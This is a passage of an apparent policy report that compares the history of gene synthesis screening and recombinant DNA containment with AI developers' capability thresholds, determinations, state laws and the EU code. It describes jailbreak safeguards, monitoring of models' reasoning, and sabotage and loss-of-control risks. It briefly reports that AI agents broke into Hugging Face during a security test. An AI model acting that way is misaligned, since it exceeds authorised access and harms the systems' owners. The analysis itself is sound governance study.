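The screening rules lasted fifteen years with hardly any outside checks, and evidently without anybody knowing how well they worked. A company had to demonstrate its screening only once, to join the IGSC, and under the 2024 Framework suppliers attested to their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, adds that no law required a supplier to do anything when it received a worrying order.

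Checks become much more important once there are penalties. In 2026 the White House introduced liability for fraud and testing by NIST in the same policy. Liability would have been hard to introduce without the testing, because a court needs something more definite than a supplier's opinion of its own software. Promises also appear to be least reliable from the organisations that most need oversight. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement that deters.

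### Somebody to maintain the text

The first gene synthesis consortium, formed in 2006, met several of the other conditions. Its members already screened, a harsh smallpox statute had alarmed them, and the FBI was working with them. But it depended on volunteers who also had companies to run, and it lapsed. The IGSC kept going and had published three versions of its protocol by 2024.

NIH had the opposite problem in 1976, when it had staff and a standing committee but no procedure for changing the Guidelines. As a result, the Guidelines hardly changed for two and a half years, while expert opinion of the hazard changed a great deal. Revision became routine after 1978. In November 1996, for instance, NIH published a proposal and invited comments, which the RAC would consider on 9 December before the director made a decision (NIH 1996).

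Public ownership did not guarantee this upkeep. HHS did not revise its 2010 screening guidance for 13 years, and during that time the consortium, a private body, tightened its own rules. By 2020 commenters were telling HHS that companies applied the guidance inconsistently. The guidance had lasted in the sense that nobody had withdrawn it, but it no longer served its purpose of making companies' results agree.

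The better argument for public ownership is that it gives outsiders a say. Anybody could comment on the 2009 HHS draft, and HHS changed it in response to the 22 comments it received. Only members can change the IGSC protocol, so a small supplier or hospital laboratory that isn't a member can do little about a private threshold it dislikes.

### Thresholds that evidence could move

The Asilomar levels were guesses, and the people who set them said so. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, told state lawmakers that countries were taking precautions "in the absence of any demonstration" that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms. A threshold set this way will probably turn out to be too high or too low, and if nobody can correct it, people who know it is wrong will stop respecting it.

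The graded scale made correction easier. Paul Berg, quoted by Peterson, recalled that the Asilomar debate changed direction when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting the safety rules accordingly. Until then, some participants had been reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared making the pause permanent. With a scale, they could admit that an experiment looked dangerous now and move it to a lower level later.

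NIH lowered the containment levels as reassuring evidence came in, such as the Falmouth review and the polyoma experiment. In 1982 the RAC voted to keep the rules compulsory, and it could do so because by then they no longer obstructed most research. If the 1976 levels had still applied, many more biologists would have had reason to want the Guidelines abolished. This can't be tested, but the lowering of the levels is the best explanation of why a rule with such a speculative basis has lasted fifty years.

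HHS took the 200 base-pair figure from a commercial boundary, so the figure made no biological claim that could be disproved. According to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology, participants in the January 2010 workshop suggested a trigger based more on biology. Companies would screen double-stranded DNA of any length if it was delivered in an expression vector, the loop of DNA that lets bacteria copy a gene. HHS dropped 200 as a minimum order size but kept it as the screening window. An arbitrary number can evidently survive for years if software needs some number and nobody has the job of finding a better one. A threshold therefore doesn't strictly need to respond to evidence to last a decade, but it looks like it does need to over longer periods, or when the number gets in the way of people's work.

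### Existing practice and the demand to bind rivals

HHS could easily recommend expert review in 2010 because many suppliers were already paying for it. Existing practice also made the procedure hard to weaken. In 2009, even the two largest suppliers could not replace the experts with software, because critics only had to point out that other companies were already doing better. John Mulligan of Blue Heron told Lok that the companies might sign different documents but would arrive at the same thing, and he was right about the main steps.

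Scientists had formed similar habits before NIH could compel them. Peterson reports that in the summer of 1974 a commercial supplier sent Maxine Singer's laboratory restriction enzymes, the proteins that cut DNA, with a printed notice. It said the company was supplying them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the experiments the Berg letter had asked scientists to avoid. The laboratory grades were also adapted from rules for tumour viruses that some laboratories already followed.

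EK2 and EK3 called for weakened strains that nobody had finished building, and NIH later dropped one of the three EK grades. But NIH relaxed biological containment mainly because the ordinary laboratory strain proved safer than people had feared, and it would presumably have done so even if weakened strains had been widely available. The episode is therefore weak evidence that thresholds borrowed from existing practice last longer than invented ones. Existing compliance made adoption cheaper and quicker, but it is hard to tell whether it also helped the thresholds last, particularly in gene synthesis, where the compliance figures came mostly from the companies.

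Commercial rivalry played little part in the recombinant DNA rules. Peterson mentions senior researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle at Asilomar, but the rules' main authors were not competing for customers, and there is no sign that drug companies campaigned to have one another regulated. The Guidelines lasted anyway, so private thresholds can last without companies wanting to bind their rivals.

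In 2010 Tucker thought DNA suppliers did not need to be bound either. He argued that they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating while the others cooperate, but all lose if everybody cheats. He pointed to the low cost of screening and to an illicit market too small to support a rogue supplier. He also cited Stephen Maurer, who had helped write the German association's code, as saying that screening is not voluntary if a company has to do it to compete.

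By 2026, suppliers were asking for a law, which suggests that skipping screening had become more profitable, as Carter and Friedman had predicted in 2015. Tucker's reasoning held only as long as screening cost companies very little. The companies' demands may have helped make the latest funding condition stricter, but they have not yet led to a law.

### Self-regulation under threat of law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why firms restrain themselves when a stricter law is in prospect. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so a milder voluntary rule can be enough to prevent a campaign. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6, leaving a net gain of 4. If the industry voluntarily adopts a milder rule worth 5, the public does better by not campaigning, and the industry avoids the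 strict law. An offer worth less than 4 would not stop the campaign, so in this simple case the public cannot lose from an offer that stops it.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether the threat of regulation affects firms, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of that threat. They found that a greater threat led firms to release smaller amounts of toxic chemical waste. The measure is indirect, since the reasons people join such groups may also influence firms in other ways, but the result fits the theory.

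In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), Lyon distinguished two motives for voluntary action. An industry may act together to prevent a law. American chemical manufacturers did this after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, when their association required members to join a safety programme called Responsible Care. A single firm may instead act to bring a law about. DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, volunteered in 1988 to stop making them. Its patents had expired, its profit margins were low, and it was ahead in developing substitutes. Its offer gave regulators credible evidence that a ban was affordable. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, and DuPont gained more from it than any competitor.

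The Asilomar scientists and the 2006 consortium resemble the chemical manufacturers, and the suppliers now lobbying Congress resemble DuPont. In both histories, the threat of legislation helps explain why people wrote a threshold, but it explains much less well why the threshold lasted. The first consortium lapsed while the smallpox statute was still in force. The recombinant DNA bills had failed by the end of 1978, and NIH relaxed its rules over the next three years. Reduced fear of Congress could explain that change, but so could the favourable evidence that arrived in the same years, and the RAC voted to keep the rules compulsory when no serious bill was pending.

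Local laws served mainly as an argument for a national standard. In March 1978, two House committees approved bills to bar or limit local rules. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* notes that one bill would have allowed state rules only where "necessary" to protect local health, a test that usually demands strict proof. Since nobody could prove that the research was dangerous, few local rules would have met that test. Universities wanted such a law to stop a patchwork of local rules from spreading. Only a few places adopted their own rules, most of them copied the NIH Guidelines, and the Guidelines survived without such a law.

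### Whether private rules block stronger ones

A private threshold may also last because it prevents a better government rule. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea in experiments that told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes, then measured their support for strict environmental laws. Fairly modest programmes reduced support in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry took part.

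In Malhotra (2019), people first said whether they wanted the government to ban plastic packaging for food and drink. They then learned that either half or all of the companies had promised containers with either 30 or 70 percent recycled content. In simulations based on the results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all of them adopted the weaker 30 percent rule, and 4 percent when all of them adopted the 70 percent rule. A weak rule that every company adopted therefore gave most of the protection against regulation that a strong one did. This finding is useful to the gene synthesis industry, which can say that 80 percent of it already screens.

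Lyon replies that the public can still change its mind. Activists who accept a voluntary rule keep the money and energy they would have spent on a campaign, and if the rule disappoints them, they can ask for a law that builds on it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) reaches a less optimistic result. In its model of firms, activists and regulators over time, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

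The reply also assumes that people can tell what the voluntary rule is worth. If the public in the earlier example believes the industry's offer is worth 5 when it is worth 1, it stays at home and ends up with 1 instead of 4. Malhotra's figures suggest that people notice how many firms have signed more readily than what the firms agreed to do. DNA screening is especially easy to misjudge because outsiders can count a consortium's members but, until NIST begins its tests, have no good way to tell which orders those members miss.

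Neither history shows a private threshold permanently blocking a public one. The House bill of 1978 would have extended the scientists' rules to everybody, and the screening policies of 2024 and 2026 built on the suppliers' procedure. Some of the people who wrote the private rules wanted this. Markus Fischer, the chief architect of the German code, expected "appropriate legislation" to complement it once the field matured, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*. The private thresholds more plausibly delayed public ones. The government's advisers called for compulsory screening in 2006, and twenty years later Congress still has not required it. The officials who chose voluntary guidance gave other reasons, chiefly flexibility and foreign competition, but a reassuring estimate of the industry's compliance probably made the matter seem less urgent.

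### What two related cases cannot prove

The NIH Guidelines lasted without companies lobbying to bind their rivals, so that one history is enough to show that such lobbying is not necessary. Showing that a condition is necessary is harder. Both histories had a government lever, but many failures would have had one too, and two successes cannot show that a third would be impossible without it. Only the comparison between grantees and companies makes the argument for the lever stronger than that. The two histories also cover at most two of the 128 possible combinations of seven conditions that can each be present or absent.

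The same reasoning applies to explanations not on the list. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) credit the success of the recombinant DNA rules to the scientists' willingness to pause, their concern for public health and their openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. These probably helped, but the IGSC's founders wrote their protocol in private, and its main procedures lasted too. The recombinant DNA scientists' openness also had limits. Peterson reports that when Jonathan Beckwith of Science for the People could not attend Asilomar, the organisers declined to invite the younger member he suggested.

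The two histories are also not independent. Both took place in one country and in neighbouring fields, NIH's parent department wrote the screening guidance, and the second group of authors could look back at the first. This report also chose both cases because governments adopted the thresholds. A fair test would include private thresholds that governments ignored, but those leave fewer documents.

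A threshold can also last without preventing harm. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research or to a mail-order gene, which may be because the safeguards were good, because the hazard was small or because no competent person tried to cause one. The NIH Guidelines have lasted through fifty years of revisions and elections, while the November 2026 screening policy has not yet been through either.

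## 2023 to 2026: AI developers set capability thresholds and governments respond

The AI developer Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy graded precautions by AI Safety Level (ASL). According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of the early versions, ASL-2 precautions applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 precautions to models that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or could do AI research on their own. Anthropic loosely modelled these first AI thresholds on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, much as the Asilomar scientists had adapted their laboratory levels from the National Cancer Institute's.

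OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar documents. The governments had asked for thresholds but let each company choose the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

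### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. It has to name a dangerous capability, a test for it, a safeguard and who decides whether the model has that capability.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI first runs automated tests that it can repeat on many versions of a model, and then slower studies, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from it. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence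 and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

A model's capability level determines when its safeguards must be ready. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post introducing the framework's second version, OpenAI said that before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs them during development, when only the company's staff and systems can use it. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company may change these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

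These definitions are imprecise. AI Lab Watch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the biological threshold does not make clear whether the model must help one in 10,000 novices or all of them. The word "sufficiently" is no clearer. An outsider could not use the threshold to work out which models have passed it.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company terms, a model now crosses the threshold if it could do the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new biological or chemical weapon. Before May 2026, the policy described the threshold in terms of helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to reach, because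 a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has passed a capability threshold, and publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a report. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the trust must also approve the reviewers.

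### "Reached" and "cannot rule out"

A determination is a developer's published finding that a model has reached a threshold, or that this cannot be ruled out. Both findings can trigger the same safeguards, but the second does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. Similarly, if a thermometer accurate to half a degree reads 37.8°C, nursery staff may sensibly send a child home because they cannot rule out a fever of 38°C, even though they have not confirmed one.

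Most of the main findings since 2025 have been of the weaker kind, or have been negative:

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons threshold for ASL-3 | Cannot rule out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
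| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research (AI R&D-4) | Not reached, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not reached |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Not reached, with uncertainty |
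| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no particular model | AI research | Met, because of expected progress |

Anthropic's evidence in May 2025 included a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold, although it had not established this, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. These were measures to secure the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and to prevent misuse.

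In October 2024, Anthropic had outlined the misuse safeguards as four layers. It would loosen the model's restrictions only for certain users, and run separate AI programs to check questions and answers as they appeared. Slower monitoring would catch what those programs missed. Staff would look for new "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, and retrain the checking programs to block them.

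OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent two months later. It treated the model as High although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.

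This kind of precaution burdens a company less than it may seem to, since each of these models went on sale with its safeguards in place. It also spares the company from having to prove that a model would help novices build a biological weapon. A company that waited for proof might get it only after an attack, because nobody can ethically let novices try to build such a weapon, and the tests instead measure plans, knowledge and parts of the laboratory work.

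The June 2026 finding is harder to interpret. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not passed CB-2. That is consistent with the threshold's new wording, under which giving help is not enough. Because Anthropic had revised the threshold only two weeks earlier, on 26 May, readers cannot compare the finding directly with earlier ones. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to get the result it wanted.

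### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's determination for Astra is the clearest case of a company moving from the weaker claim to the stronger. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when told only the goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days.

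OpenAI acted on the weaker finding by pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. Only the Critical level requires safeguards during development. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after more tests, it believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI began the public release two days later but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

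Critics could reasonably ask what Critical means if a company can release a model within days of finding it Critical. OpenAI answers that its framework never banned such models and only required good enough safeguards, which is a fair reading of the text. OpenAI judges both the model and the safeguards, and under this reading the second judgement matters as much as the first.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also revising the Preparedness Framework. In July, some of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use,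 and again before public release. It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's other main threshold concerns AI systems that speed up the development of better AI systems, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of this threshold then in force, AI R&D-4, which covered fully automating the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out now took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the safeguard would not depend entirely on such a finding.

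*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited partly to a bot, describes the current version of Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic would reach it with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

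This threshold has been hard to apply even though, unlike most capability thresholds, it contains a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

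METR also spent 11 weeks measuring the acceleration, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is just under a doubling, but the interval includes values well below and well above one. Better statistics might narrow the range, but the baseline is also open to argument, because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI.

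Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This does not count as a doubling under the policy, which measures the models' progress, not staff output. The figure also came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and, like most people, did not see the unredacted version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.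 In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is plausible, because helping other developers speed up would add to the risk the threshold exists to limit, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping its lead.

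Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic said it had based the determination "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

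A forecast is a sensible trigger here because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Playtech's Romanian report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* stresses that the finding does not mean Anthropic has a system that can improve itself without people.

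Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic had already completed one planned safeguard, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in early October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had compared the system with the combined results of the outsiders it pays to look for jailbreaks.

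### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* and its first revisions set definite consequences for passing a threshold. The spring 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

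The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic says in the policy that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the main additions are a Risk Report every three to six months, an outside expert review in some cases, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

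Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If it stopped and its competitors did not, less careful developers would still build the most dangerous models. Suppliers of synthetic DNA made a similar complaint when they lost orders to firms that did not screen, but they kept screening and asked the government to make the other firms do the same. Anthropic weakened its own obligation before any such law existed for AI developers. Where its policy now requires only a report or a plan when a model reaches a given capability, it is closer to a promise to take the matter seriously than to a threshold.

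Anthropic had already made smaller revisions to its policy. After the first year it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Some changes improved the policy, such as the clearer definition of doubled progress in April 2026. By July 2026, less than three years after the first version, Anthropic had written nine versions of the policy it had to follow.

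Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as version 3.1 explicitly states. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted this. The delay shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay its policy does not require, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a close rival were about to overtake it.

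### State laws that require a framework

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have all taken up frontier AI legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. A developer that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

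SB 53 requires each developer to have a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no capability thresholds and adopts none from Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company. Each developer decides where to set its thresholds and whether a model has reached them.

Legislators set the numbers in the law. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The computing and revenue thresholds determine who must have a framework, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines which harms it must address. None of these figures defines when a model becomes dangerous. A firm with annual revenue of $400 million could train a model with twice the threshold number of operations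 and still not need a framework, though it would have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

Companies can also write a separate document to comply with the law instead of using their voluntary policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, the law requires Anthropic to follow only the weaker document.

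New York nearly went further than California. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have let the state challenge a developer's judgement directly. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The difference between the 100 deaths in the June bill and the 50 in SB 53 had no scientific basis, as both figures simply stood for a very large number.

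### The European code

The European Union has taken over more of the procedure. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

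The code requires each signatory to have a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, based on what a model can do, and to say which safeguards apply to each tier. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also report on each model to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, have independent evaluators test it. These requirements closely resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing, except that neither company treated manipulation as a main category.

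The developer still chooses where each tier begins, so the code adopts the companies' procedure in much more detail than SB 53 does, but not their numbers. The developer also makes the first judgement on each model, but European officials receive the reasoning and can use the Act to request more information, evaluate the model themselves and fine the developer.

### The White House accord and later proposals

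The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the companies' existing procedures. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee on safety. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own process, but the accord gives the government no power to act on the findings.

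Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Zvi thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the existing Frontier Act proposal, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. Calvin objected that the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. DNA suppliers and universities had also wanted uniform national rules, but their debate was about who would enforce an accepted standard. For AI, a national law could remove the states' requirements before anyone has agreed on a standard to replace them.

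At the end of November, Amodei went further and proposed that companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and that government agencies or licensed organisations test it. Regulators could block its training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. This would move the final judgement from the developer to the government, as the White House did for sequences of concern when it gave the list to NIST.

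OpenAI made a different proposal at about the same time, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The leading developers would share a series of capability thresholds, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next one, so that careful companies were not at a commercial disadvantage. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company considers the nearest thing to an IQ score for models. Companies could report comparable figures if they used the same text and method. But two models with the same perplexity can differ in how accurately they answer questions about viruses, or in how reliably they refuse to answer them,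 so perplexity would not replace the separate tests for biology and cybersecurity.

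## Do AI developers' determinations meet these conditions

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed slowing AI development, and journalists looked for a precedent. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) offers Asilomar as one. It treats both cases as collective action problems, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does, and credits the biologists with solving theirs.

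### Asilomar as a model for AI

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) focuses more on what followed the pause than on the pause itself. The scientists sorted their experiments into tiers of containment, which Abiri says allowed decades of research without a documented public health incident. His source for that record is Paul Berg, who organised the conference. The record doesn't show that containment prevented harm, because if the research was harmless all along, the result would have been the same under weaker rules. But Abiri is right that graded safeguards let the research continue, which a ban would not have done.

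Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) favors Cambridge's citizen review board as a model and claims that biotechnology companies settled in the city because its rules were clear. The companies may have come mainly for Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the rules evidently did not keep them away.

Critics of the comparison often point to commercial incentives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* accepts that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but says that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for customers ahead of stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) notes that scientists used to raise the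 alarm about new techniques, whereas now technology magnates do.

Some of the scientists of 1975 had commercial interests too. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on gene splicing in 1974, the year they signed the letter asking for a pause. DNA suppliers are better evidence that companies can keep safety commitments despite competition, because they compete for the same orders and many have voluntarily screened them for two decades. But screening has been a small share of most suppliers' costs, whereas an AI developer that stops training new models could lose its market. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI companies will keep a promise when doing so is expensive, but less of a reason when it costs them little.

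Rival states are a harder problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Abiri replies that a lead gained by dropping safeguards does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But the same figure also supports Bessent's view, because a country that is two percent ahead would soon lose its lead if it paused alone. Abiri's argument works better for safeguards that let development continue, as the recombinant DNA rules did. Those rules also differed from country to country and needed no treaty.

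Abiri concedes that AI is difficult to monitor, because developers work inside commercial clouds and a thief can copy a model's weights. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips practical only for running existing ones. Governments could then rely on the hardware instead of the companies' word. However, this would enforce a pause rather than a threshold, and the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

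Biologists have paused another field since 1974. In December 2024, scientists called for a halt to work towards mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the halt to five conditions. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into it, the community was small, no state had staked its position on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. AI plainly does not meet the conditions on commercial money and state competition. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite estimates that mirror bacteria may become possible within decades, so the pioneers gave up a distant prospect rather than a product. One short success also cannot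 show that all five conditions were necessary.

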